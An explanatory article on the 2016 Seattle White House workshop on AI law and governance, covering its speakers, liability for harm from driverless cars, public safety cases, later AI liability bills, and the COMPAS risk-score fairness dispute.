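# The 2016 White House and University of Washington workshop on the law and governance of AI

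## What was the Seattle workshop, and who took part?

On the afternoon of Tuesday 24 May 2016, the White House and the University of Washington held a public workshop in Seattle on legal and policy questions about artificial intelligence (AI). It was the first in a series of events that the Obama administration ran that summer, ahead of a government report on AI in October. The central question in Seattle was whether the government should regulate AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016), published the next day.

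The White House acted through its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP led the public workshops. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across executive departments and agencies. An NSTC subcommittee wrote the report that followed the workshops, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the October report), dated 12 October 2016.

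Much of the progress that had caught the government's attention came from machine learning, a statistical way of deriving a rule from data. As the October report explains, a practitioner starts with past cases, such as a company's log-in attempts, each marked as fraudulent or genuine, and divides them into a training set and a test set. The practitioner then chooses a model, a mathematical structure that can represent many possible rules depending on the values of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Training is the search for values that score well on an objective function, which typically rewards a close match to the training set and also rewards simpler rules. The practitioner then uses the test set to check whether the resulting rule works on cases that were not used in training. In the older "expert systems", programmers wrote the rules themselves, after asking specialists how they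 made decisions. A trained model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and an engineer can read every one exactly and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why the rule works, which is one reason the subject interests lawyers.

### The announcement of 3 May 2016

Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced the series three weeks beforehand in a post on the White House blog. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) quotes the post at length. Felten wrote that OSTP would co-host four public workshops with academic and non-profit organisations, and that the workshops would contribute to a public report later that year. He added that a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the NSTC subcommittee) would hold its first meeting the following week.

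Felten gave both hopes and worries as reasons. After years of slow progress, a run of research breakthroughs had brought momentum and investment into the field. AI was still confined to narrow tasks, but its influence was growing. Doctors might use it to find patterns in medical data, teachers might use it to fit lessons to each pupil, and self-driving vehicles might save thousands of lives. Felten also worried that some existing jobs would be lost and that AI systems could be hard to predict, even as people came to rely on them to advise on decisions and to operate machinery. Those two uses match the two panels in Seattle fairly closely. *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (Darrow, 2016), Fortune's report of the announcement, added autonomous weapons to the list of worries, a subject Felten's post had not mentioned.

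Felten said the NSTC subcommittee would follow advances in AI inside government, in industry and abroad, and help coordinate what federal agencies did with the technology. Until the end of the administration, it would also push for more use of AI in public services, through efforts such as pilot projects, in fields ranging from city planning to criminal justice. The October report adds two further tasks, technical and policy advice and consultation on federal research priorities. None of the listed tasks involved making rules for industry. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, as did seven White House offices. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce.

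### Four workshops or five

Sources from the time count four workshops, and the October report counts five. Its list runs as follows:

- 24 May, Seattle: law and governance
- 7 June, Washington, DC: AI for social good
- 23 June, Palo Alto: emerging topics and societal benefit
- 28 June, Pittsburgh: safety and control
- 7 July, New York: social and economic impacts

The extra event was the one in Palo Alto, which OSTP held with Stanford University at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. It was not among the four that Inside Privacy (2016) listed the day after Felten's announcement, and it seems to have become part of the public plan only very late. On 16 June, Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, described the series as half finished after two workshops and gave the Pittsburgh event as the next. Either OSTP added Palo Alto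 in the last week or officials counted it as part of the series afterwards. Ryan Calo, who had helped to organise the first workshop, still referred to "four major workshops" in *Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy* (Calo, 2017).

The Seattle workshop, held in a single afternoon, went by three titles. The university billed it as "Artificial Intelligence: Law and Policy". It appears as "Legal and Governance Implications of Artificial Intelligence" in the White House's first list and as "AI, Law, and Governance" in the October report.

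### The afternoon and its programme

The University of Washington's advance notice scheduled the workshop for 1:30 to 5 p.m. in a courtroom at the School of Law, with a reception afterwards. Admission was free, anyone could register, and the university planned a live stream. The notice lists the Seattle organisers as the School of Law and the Tech Policy Lab, a university unit that Calo co-directed. The October report also lists the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, as a host. This matches Felten's statement in May that the council would co-host two of the workshops. The October report lists New York as the other.

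The Tech Policy Lab (2016) said the workshop was meant to put AI experts from universities and industry "in conversation with government officials" who wanted to develop a sound policy framework. Calo told MIT Technology Review that a key aim was to help the public understand where the technology stood and where it was going. Boyle (2016) reported the same day, in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, that the auditorium was full, and MIT Technology Review's reporter found entrepreneurs, academics and members of the public there.

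Etzioni was to open with an overview of the state of AI, and two panels would follow. The university described the first as being about decisions made with AI in the private or public sector. The second was about practical deployment, and the examples in the university's notice were when the government might reasonably hand mail delivery over to robots and how safe autonomous flight must be before anyone uses it for deliveries. In a preview, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described the second panel more narrowly, as covering the logistics of using intelligent machines in government operations.

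MIT Technology Review reported on a panel about "artificial wisdom", a title that does not appear in the advance notice. The discussion centered on an algorithm that predicts who will commit crimes, so this was probably the first of the two panels. Jack Balkin probably sat on it, since the magazine quotes him in connection with the algorithm. The notices and press accounts do not list the other speakers by panel.

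### The speakers

Twelve speakers are known by name. The university's notice has eleven of them, with their posts.

Four participants worked at the White House: Felten; R. David Edelman, special assistant to the president for economic and technology policy; Camille Fischer, a policy advisor at the National Economic Council; and Terah Lyons, a policy advisor at OSTP. Lyons was also executive secretary of the NSTC subcommittee that wrote the October report, so she and Felten were involved in both the workshop and the subcommittee.

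Two professors of computer science at the University of Washington provided the technical expertise. Oren Etzioni was also chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Pedro Domingos had written *The Master Algorithm* (2015), a book on machine learning that sorts AI researchers into five "tribes" by method, including those who reason with logical symbols and those who build networks loosely modelled on the brain. The NSTC subcommittee later borrowed this classification for the October report.

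Lawyers made up the largest group outside government. Kellye Testy was dean of the host law school and president of the Association of American Law Schools. Calo was an assistant professor at the same school, and Balkin was a law professor at Yale. Deirdre Mulligan was an associate professor in Berkeley's School of Information and co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology. Kate Crawford, a social scientist, was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research in New York and a senior researcher at New York University's Information Law Institute, which hosted the last workshop of the series.

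The twelfth speaker is Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars. Both the advance notice and the Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), posted three days after the event, omit his name, but three press accounts indicate that he spoke. Boyle put him among the experts who debated the options before the full auditorium, MIT Technology Review quoted a proposal of his, and Conn reported a question he raised about safety. These separate accounts outweigh the two lists, particularly as the later list follows the order of the earlier one closely enough to suggest copying. The programme had also been growing since the start of the month. The first announcement, as Silicon Valley Robotics (2016) reproduced it, had only seven names and did not include Edelman, Balkin, Fischer or Lyons.

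The twelve speakers were strong on law, and four of them held posts at the University of Washington. Crawford was the only one from a large technology company. The second panel covered delivery robots and autonomous flight, but none of the twelve came from a company that makes such machines or from the agencies that regulate vehicles and aircraft.

### Etzioni's overview

Etzioni gave a mixed audience a modest account of what AI could do in 2016. According to MIT Technology Review, he said machine learning was in its Dark Ages and that its systems generally worked well only on well-structured problems, such as board games and highway driving. A board game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a highway has marked lanes and traffic that mostly moves the same way. A city street or a hospital ward is much less regular. Figures in the October report also show strong performance on a narrow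 task. On a well-known image-recognition test, where people made errors about 5 percent of the time, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015.

Despite these limits, he favoured AI that works alongside people and makes them safer and more efficient. He gave the example of hospitals, where he said errors were the third-leading cause of death in the United States, and argued that patients were dying for lack of properly used AI. He also called deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, "99 percent human work and human ingenuity". This was the basis for his view that people must answer for what their systems do, though the percentage is more a figure of speech than a measurement.

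Conn reported part of Etzioni's talk that the magazine left out. Etzioni argued that there was ample time to deal later with artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, and that current effort should go to matters such as jobs and privacy. He was more guarded when answering a question from the audience, saying that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex, and that people might also do harm with AI that worked properly. Conn was writing for an organisation concerned with long-term risks from AI and had reason to listen for this exchange, but she reported that the preference for near-term problems set the tone for the rest of the afternoon.

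By late 2026, AI has moved from playing board games and driving on highways to agents that carry out whole tasks for their users. Etzioni still finds these agents erratic from one request to the next, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*.

### The surviving record

The fullest record of the workshop is a video, which is the best source for who sat on which panel and how speakers answered one another. The Tech Policy Lab put a recording on its website with the notice of 27 May, and *Artificial Intelligence*, an event page of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points to a full video on YouTube.

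The advance notices are good evidence of what the organisers planned but weaker evidence of what happened, as Smith's case shows. The written record of what was said is mostly journalism. The lab listed coverage by The New York Times, MIT Technology Review and The Seattle Times, and GeekWire, the local radio station KNKX and Wired also covered the workshop. Reporters chose a few sentences from a programme of three and a half hours, and they quoted some speakers more than others. The two longer accounts, by MIT Technology Review and Conn, include no remarks from Testy, Edelman, Mulligan, Fischer or Lyons, who make up nearly half of the known speakers. Stanford CIS's *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future*, an extract from Wired's article of the following week, includes comments that Calo and Smith may have made in interviews rather than on stage.

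The October report is the official source, but it contains little about the Seattle workshop. Its attendance figure of more than 2,000 people in person covers all the public events combined. According to the report, the outside co-hosts also arranged separate meetings or conference sessions alongside each workshop, and government staff attended them. Officials may therefore have heard discussions in Seattle with no camera or press present.

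## Who should answer when an AI system causes harm, and did AI need new regulation?

Press accounts of the Seattle workshop tend to mix the questions of liability and regulation. MIT Technology Review, for instance, reported Etzioni's view of regulation together with a remark about responsibility for harm. Liability concerns who pays after an AI system has hurt somebody, which courts mostly decide case by case under law much older than computers. Regulation means rules that a legislature or agency sets in advance, such as a test that a car must pass before it goes on sale.

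Liability and regulation affect each other. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual argument that a company expecting to pay for injuries has a financial reason to look for dangers before release. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from an American advocacy group, describes an approach in which lawmakers give companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for measures such as outside audits. But a country can have strict liability and few advance rules, or the reverse, so the view that regulation was premature in 2016 did not settle who should pay for harm.

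### A driverless car hits a pedestrian

American injury law varies by state, but an injured person can generally sue on two main grounds. The first is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. The second is product liability, which holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by a defect in a product's manufacture (the item departs from its design), design or warnings. Liability for a manufacturing defect is usually strict, meaning that the claimant need not prove carelessness.

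In an invented case, a driverless car injures a woman on a crossing at dusk because its software recognised her too late. The owner had sent the car on an errand. The car maker built the vehicle and bought the driving software from a supplier.

In an ordinary crash, a negligence claim would centre on the driver's inattention. Here the owner was not driving, so the woman would have to find another lapse by the owner, such as an ignored recall notice or a muddy sensor. The car maker may have been careless in letting the system run at dusk after testing it mostly in daylight. The supplier may have been careless if its engineers saw late detections in trials and released the software anyway. To prove either, she needs test records and internal messages that the companies hold. American courts can order the companies to hand these over, but experts who can interpret them are expensive, and a modest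 injury may not justify the cost. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI, calls this an impossible burden when the evidence sits inside a few laboratories, but that is too strong for an ordinary road injury.

Product liability law almost entirely excludes the owner, because the owner neither made nor sold the car. The car maker can still be liable even if the fault was wholly in the supplier's code, because a manufacturer is responsible for the finished product, including parts it bought. The supplier may also be liable for a defective component.

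The woman still has to show a defect. If every car of that model runs the same software, and the software worked as intended, there was no manufacturing defect and she must show that the design was defective. In many states that means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that an AI system can change after release, so there may be no fixed design to judge. The supplier might also object that software is not a product, but the same article says courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. It cites a case in which a court let a product liability claim go ahead against the developer of a chatbot.

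If the woman wins, who finally pays still depends on the liability rules and any contract between the companies. Suppose the court awards $1 million and puts 70 percent of the blame on the supplier and 30 percent on the car maker. If the two are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the whole sum from either company, which must then recover the other's share. If liability is only several, the car maker owes her $300,000, and she may never collect the remaining $700,000 if the supplier is bankrupt. A contract between the companies can also shift the cost from one to the other.

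Recent proposals for AI in general divide liability differently. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use), and would void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to others. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would be more lenient toward deployers, who could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

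### "My robot did it"

Etzioni's best-known remark of the afternoon, quoted by both Boyle and MIT Technology Review, was that "My robot did it" is not an excuse. The magazine also included an appeal to take responsibility for what robots, AI and algorithms do, and reported that Etzioni thought it was far too early to talk about regulating AI.

These positions are reasonably consistent. If people design, train and deploy the systems, a court can hold people responsible for harm caused by a robot much as it does for harm caused by a truck. This requires no special statute, and no one in 2016 had to predict what the machines of 2026 would do.

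The principle rules out one defence. California has since enacted a rule of this kind, AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming the autonomy of an AI system. According to the website Humanoid Liability, they can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the injured person shared the fault, or that they took ordinary care. Under such a rule, the car maker and the supplier would still have every defence they were likely to use.

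Etzioni's principle requires a human to answer for the harm but does not specify which one. The owner, the car maker and the supplier could all accept it and still blame one another. Boyle reports that Smith's reply to the question of what happens when a machine causes harm was "It depends". Boyle had in mind machines that refuse a loan, crash a car or discriminate by race or gender, and those harms fall under different bodies of law with different defendants. In his short account, Boyle does not say what Smith thought the answer depended on. Boyle also put the two remarks side by side himself, so Smith may not have been answering Etzioni directly.

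Smith has been more definite about cars elsewhere. In a law review article, Smith (2017) expected the developers and manufacturers of automated driving systems to be defendants in injury cases. By February 2026, Smith held that the companies that develop and deploy these vehicles "are the drivers" (Stanford CIS, 2026). In the invented case, that view would largely clear the owner and leave the car maker and the supplier to dispute which of them was the driver.

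The principle also gives less support to Etzioni's view of regulation than it first appears to. Compensation comes after the injury, and the prospect of paying it deters only a company that expects victims to prove their case and has enough money to lose. A rule requiring tests at dusk could have protected the woman before the car reached her street. The better argument for waiting is that in 2016 it was hard to tell which rules would make driverless cars safer. Smith's proposal was meant to address that difficulty while keeping the public informed.

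### Smith's public safety case

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to MIT Technology Review, Smith wanted each company to make such a case publicly for its autonomous vehicles, establish measures of safety, and monitor them for as long as the systems were in use. Smith had set out the idea in more detail, in three parts, four months earlier in a piece from Stanford CIS (2016).

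First, the developer explains what it means by reasonable safety. For the car in the example, this might be fewer injuries per million miles than human drivers cause on the same streets, with separate figures for daylight and dusk. The developer then explains how it will determine whether the system meets that definition, perhaps with simulations, track tests and supervised driving. Finally, it explains how it will keep checking this over the system's life. A car that passed may behave differently after a software update, so the company has to keep collecting the figures and decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the car.

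Smith expected a candid case to keep public expectations from running too high or too low, reassure regulators who were wary of vouching for unfamiliar machines, and set a norm for judging amateur projects. Smith also thought developers should tell the public if their system was too immature for a safety philosophy. The case might also help in court, where the injured woman's lawyer could compare the company's promises with its actions, but this is an inference and does not appear in the accounts of Smith's remarks.

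Smith preferred this to fixed technical rules because he thought any design requirements at such an early stage could get in the way of a safer machine, according to Stanford CIS's extract from Wired. A rule that every car must have a particular sensor, for instance, would bind a company that had found a better one. A safety case leaves the design open but requires evidence that the result is safe. Smith also told the Seattle audience that public debate needed "a diversity of approaches", which a single federal standard would not have provided.

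The obvious objection is that the company would be judging itself. It would choose the measure, gather the data and announce whether it had passed, and it could pick a flattering comparison at each stage. Koopman (2023), in testimony to Congress on self-driving cars, argued that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety, and that the federal government should require them to follow their own industry's safety standards. Smith has since supplied evidence for the objection in written answers to senators. *Professor Bryant Walker Smith’s Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* describes some companies as "at best, sloppy" with safety-critical data and gives the robotaxi operator Cruise as an example.

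Publicity is a partial remedy, because rivals, researchers and reporters can attack a weak case. *Developing Danger* (Smith 2014) set out an earlier version of the proposal that went further. Under that version, a developer that wants a particular decision from a regulator, such as permission to register a new vehicle, documents its plans for design, testing, marketing and monitoring and presents them publicly as a safety case. The agency and interested parties comment, and the developer must answer them in public. The developer still proposes the standard, but the agency decides whether the case is reasonable and makes its permission conditional on the developer's keeping to it. The magazine's brief quotation from Seattle doesn't mention an agency, so the written account leaves unclear whether Smith was offering this stronger version or a voluntary one.

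### What the government was prepared to do

"We are nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI," Felten said, according to MIT Technology Review. He added that the challenge was to keep AI safe, controllable and predictable as it became smarter. Felten was ruling out a general law for a technology with thousands of uses, but not rules for particular uses such as cars and aircraft. Federal agencies already regulated these uses, and the federal vehicle policy of September 2016 and the October report would take them up.

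Calo similarly told the magazine that the idea was for government to leave regulation aside and use its "many other levers", such as procurement and coordination among agencies. Through procurement, the government can set terms by contract as a customer, without waiting for Congress. A postal service buying delivery robots, for example, could refuse any model whose maker withheld its test results or crash logs. Suppliers might then find it simplest to meet the same terms for all their customers. Coordination is useful because the agencies responsible for cars, aircraft and medical devices face related problems with machine learning. By sharing expertise, they can avoid learning the subject separately or making conflicting demands.

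Neither measure would do much for the woman on the crossing, who was hit by a privately owned car. Calo does not seem to have thought existing standards were adequate. In an interview before the event, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *White House to come to UW*, he said the government was not trying to control the use of AI. But he said it lacked very good standards for regulating AI in cars, in drones or on the stock market, where a failure could hurt people or disrupt trading.

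The agreement in Seattle was therefore fairly narrow. None of the speakers whom reporters quoted called for a general AI law, but several academics there supported a new legal duty for people who collect data and use AI, who would be called information fiduciaries.

### The same questions in late 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes its own safety measures, so its record is a partial test of Smith's idea. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's count of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and its claim of 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68 percent lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis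 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers could make this comparison because Waymo volunteers its mileage, which other companies do not. On 11 November, however, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would have missed these incidents. The state had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and found that Waymo's corrections had not stopped them. The ban will stay until Waymo shows regulators that its cars can handle such hazards. Waymo's figures are good evidence about crashes, but the freeway incidents support a safety case in which an outside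 agency can add a measure that the company did not choose.

Federal rules on AI liability are still only proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. One sponsor argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations for verification. A separate draft, the CLAIM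 Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act is aimed at the most advanced models, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car would probably still have to sue under state injury law.

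## How can people challenge decisions made with algorithms?

Someone whom a computer has judged to be a risk may not know it. The day before the workshop, Calo gave KNKX the example of a person on the no-fly list, the US government's list of people whom airlines must refuse to carry. He said no dossier would show the person exactly what was going on, because software had combed through a lot of information and produced a likelihood that the person was a problem. He asked how someone could appeal that.

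The traveller would want to know that an algorithm was involved, learn why it produced that result, and have any mistake corrected. Meeting one of these demands does not meet the others. An airline clerk could tell the traveller about the list without knowing why the name was on it. A full explanation of the formula would be of little use if no official had the power to change the entry. And an official could clear up a mix-up with someone of the same name without explaining the software.

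Calo's example simplifies the real no-fly list somewhat. Government agencies nominate people for the list, and a complaints procedure already existed in 2016. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that the procedure was unfair. The government then began telling US citizens and permanent residents whom airlines had turned away whether they were on the list. It sometimes summarized the reasons, but it kept much of the evidence secret.

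Older American law goes further for some private decisions. Sheila Dean, a privacy advocate who attended the workshop, mentioned the Fair Credit Reporting Act in an interview for Voices of VR's *The White House on the AI Revolution*. The act requires landlords and employers to tell applicants when they reject them because of a report from a credit bureau or background-check firm. Applicants can then see the file and dispute errors, though the bureau or firm doesn't have to reveal its formula. Dean also claimed that people own the data about them, which American law does not generally accept. She complained, fairly, that she had heard little at the workshop about people's rights over their own records.

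### Risk scores in Broward County

The "artificial wisdom" panel discussed a crime-predicting algorithm that appeared to be racially biased. MIT Technology Review does not name the algorithm, but it was almost certainly COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica had published *Machine Bias*, its investigation of COMPAS, on 23 May, the day before the workshop.

The company Northpointe sold the COMPAS software to courts and prison systems. COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records. Some concern past offences, and others ask whether a parent ever went to prison or how many friends take drugs. None asks about race. COMPAS then gives a score from 1 to 10, labelled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). In Broward County, Florida, officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

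ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters tested it. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched names and birth dates to court records to see who was charged with a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Even this simple matching was wrong in nearly 4 percent of a sample of 400 cases, which suggests that a list based on names can easily pick out the wrong person.

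For the error rates, the reporters used 7,214 people with a full two years of follow-up. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that both drew more interest from supervising agencies. Their counts give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
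| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

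Northpointe rejected the finding of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica*, issued under its later brand name, equivant, argues that the reporters chose statistics that ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending, and that the scores were equally accurate for both. The company's case rests on predictive parity, which means that people with the same rating are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. The last row of the table roughly supports the company, since about six in ten people with a higher-risk rating reoffended in each group.

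### Why both claims can hold

A hypothetical tool rates 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it rates high-risk reoffend, and 20 percent of those it rates low-risk do. A judge can therefore read the rating the same way for everybody.

In group A, the tool rates 50 people high risk and 50 low risk. Thirty of the high-risk people and 10 of the low-risk people reoffend. In group B, it rates 25 people high risk and 75 low risk, and 15 people from each category reoffend. Of the 60 people in group A who did not reoffend, 20 were rated high risk, a false positive rate of 33 percent. In group B, the rate is 14 percent, or 10 of 70. However, reoffenders were more likely to be rated low risk in group B (15 of 30, or 50 percent) than in group A (10 of 40, or 25 percent).

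The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of people with a high rating who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − *m*) reoffenders. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the formula for the false positive rate. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or catches no reoffenders. An imperfect tool therefore cannot pass both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's when the groups reoffend at different rates.

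The arithmetic does not show that COMPAS is fair, however. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites a regression in which Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, sex and criminal history who behaved similarly afterwards. Counting only high scores widened the gap in false positives to three to one. Some of the 45 percent difference may come from questions about work, friends and family, which the regression left out. Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it was hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that removing them lowered accuracy.

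In one of its replies, ProPublica wrongly said that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its own figures were 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants. A higher score did raise the odds of reoffending more for white defendants, but they started from a lower rate and still ended slightly below Black defendants.

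The data has problems too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the sample had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it does change the predictive values, so the figures in Northpointe's favour are the less reliable ones. The records also show charges rather than crimes. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist who spoke at the June workshop in Washington, told Conn that police patrol only where they expect to find criminals, which biases their data. If officers watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often than they do.

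ProPublica's main finding still holds, but so does much of Northpointe's defence. Their dispute is largely about who should bear the consequences of an imperfect tool's mistakes. Courts or legislatures have to decide that, because no statistical analysis can settle it.

### One defendant's appeal

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of fairness, a defendant could not use it to tell whether his own score was right. ProPublica describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal. The judge, who had seen that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violent crime, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. Zilly first heard of the score at that hearing.

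A public defender appealed Zilly's sentence and called Brennan, the software's inventor, as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing and did not like the idea of basing a decision on it alone. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months, the term he said he would probably have given without the score. Few defendants can bring the software's inventor to court.

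Most defendants could not check the calculation either. Defence lawyers usually saw the COMPAS scores, but Northpointe gave ProPublica only the basics of its formula and chose to keep the rest secret as proprietary. Speakers in Seattle had a different difficulty in mind. Conn reports that Crawford discussed how hard transparency can be when a program acts as a black box, and Felten told Voices of VR that some difficulty in understanding a system's choices was inherent in intelligence. Simple published models that use little more than age and past offences predict reoffending in the Broward data about as well as complicated ones, so courts need not accept secrecy for the sake of accuracy.

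Seeing the inputs can matter as much as seeing the formula. James Rivelli, who had served five years in a Massachusetts prison, told ProPublica he was surprised to score only 3 out of 10 in Broward County. COMPAS is supposed to include records from other states, so a missing record may explain the score. A defendant with a wrongly added conviction could get a score that was too high and would have no way to find the error without access to the inputs.

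Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that sentencing him with the help of a secret formula violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The state's supreme court rejected the argument in July 2016, seven weeks after the workshop. It let judges keep considering COMPAS scores as one factor among others, but required written warnings about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method. Defendants still received no explanation of how their scores were produced.

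### Balkin and the information fiduciary

Balkin told the Seattle audience that the problem was "humans using technological tools to oppress other humans" in finance, criminal justice and education, rather than the AI agents themselves. His remark directs attention to the choices people made. Northpointe wrote the questions, officials in Broward County bought the tool, and a judge in Wisconsin used it for a purpose its inventor had not intended. Nobody can usefully accuse a formula of bad faith, but a defendant can challenge any of these people or institutions.

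"Oppress" is a strong word for some of this, because it suggests intent. Unequal errors can arise when nobody wants them, as the two invented groups show. Balkin (2016) dealt with this better in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, a lecture he gave that October. He warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person with intentions sits inside the machine, and proposed the idea of "algorithmic nuisance". On this view, the harm resembles pollution. A factory that pollutes a river may bear its neighbours no ill will, but they still suffer harm from its business.

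Several academics in Seattle supported the proposal for information fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest because that person has had to trust them, as a patient trusts a doctor. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) extended the idea to businesses whose relationship with people gives them special duties about those people's information. He was also responding to a constitutional argument that American companies can make, that collecting and selling data is a form of free speech. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets cannot use that argument, and Balkin thought online companies should not be able to either.

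Under his scheme, as Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* summarises it, companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. If a budgeting app learned that a user was behind on the rent, its owner would breach the duty of care by leaving the records on an unprotected server, and the duty of confidentiality by passing them to the landlord. Steering the user towards an overpriced loan because it pays the app a commission would breach the duty of loyalty. Making money from the data would not in itself be a breach.

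MIT Technology Review's account of the Seattle discussion suggests that technologists might have to answer for training a system on poor data or for building in old prejudices about race, age or gender. That would cover COMPAS. Balkin's fiduciary duty probably would not, because Northpointe's customer was the county, and the people COMPAS scored had not chosen to trust the company with anything. His idea of algorithmic nuisance fits them better, since it concerns duties to the public at large.

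Khan and Pozen, both law professors at Columbia, doubted that the proposal would work even for the users of large platforms. A company that relies on targeted advertising gains by watching its users closely and holding their attention, whereas a doctor does not usually earn more by keeping patients unwell. The company's directors owe duties to shareholders, who profit from these practices. Khan and Pozen also feared that a fiduciary law would make lawmakers complacent about the platforms' market power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation too early.

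Balkin restated the theory in a 2020 essay, whose abstract appears in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020). He based the duties on users' dependence on companies that use their data to predict and control what they do. In response to the point about market power, he said the fiduciary model was meant to work alongside competition law, not replace it. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of complacency, though it is not evidence of how lawmakers would behave. The conflict with shareholders also looks manageable in principle, since directors must already keep a company within the law even when breaking it would be profitable. The business model is a harder problem, because a court that took loyalty seriously might have to forbid much of targeted advertising. If courts did not take it seriously, users would have little more than a rule against fraud and carelessness.

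### Trained officials and trained programmers

Crawford's two proposals concerned the people who use and build these systems. She said public institutions that rely on AI would need staff who understand the limits and biases of data and the technology, and she suggested teaching students ethics alongside programming. According to Voices of VR, she also wanted computer scientists to work more with other disciplines, and thought that talk of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, drew attention away from subtler problems.

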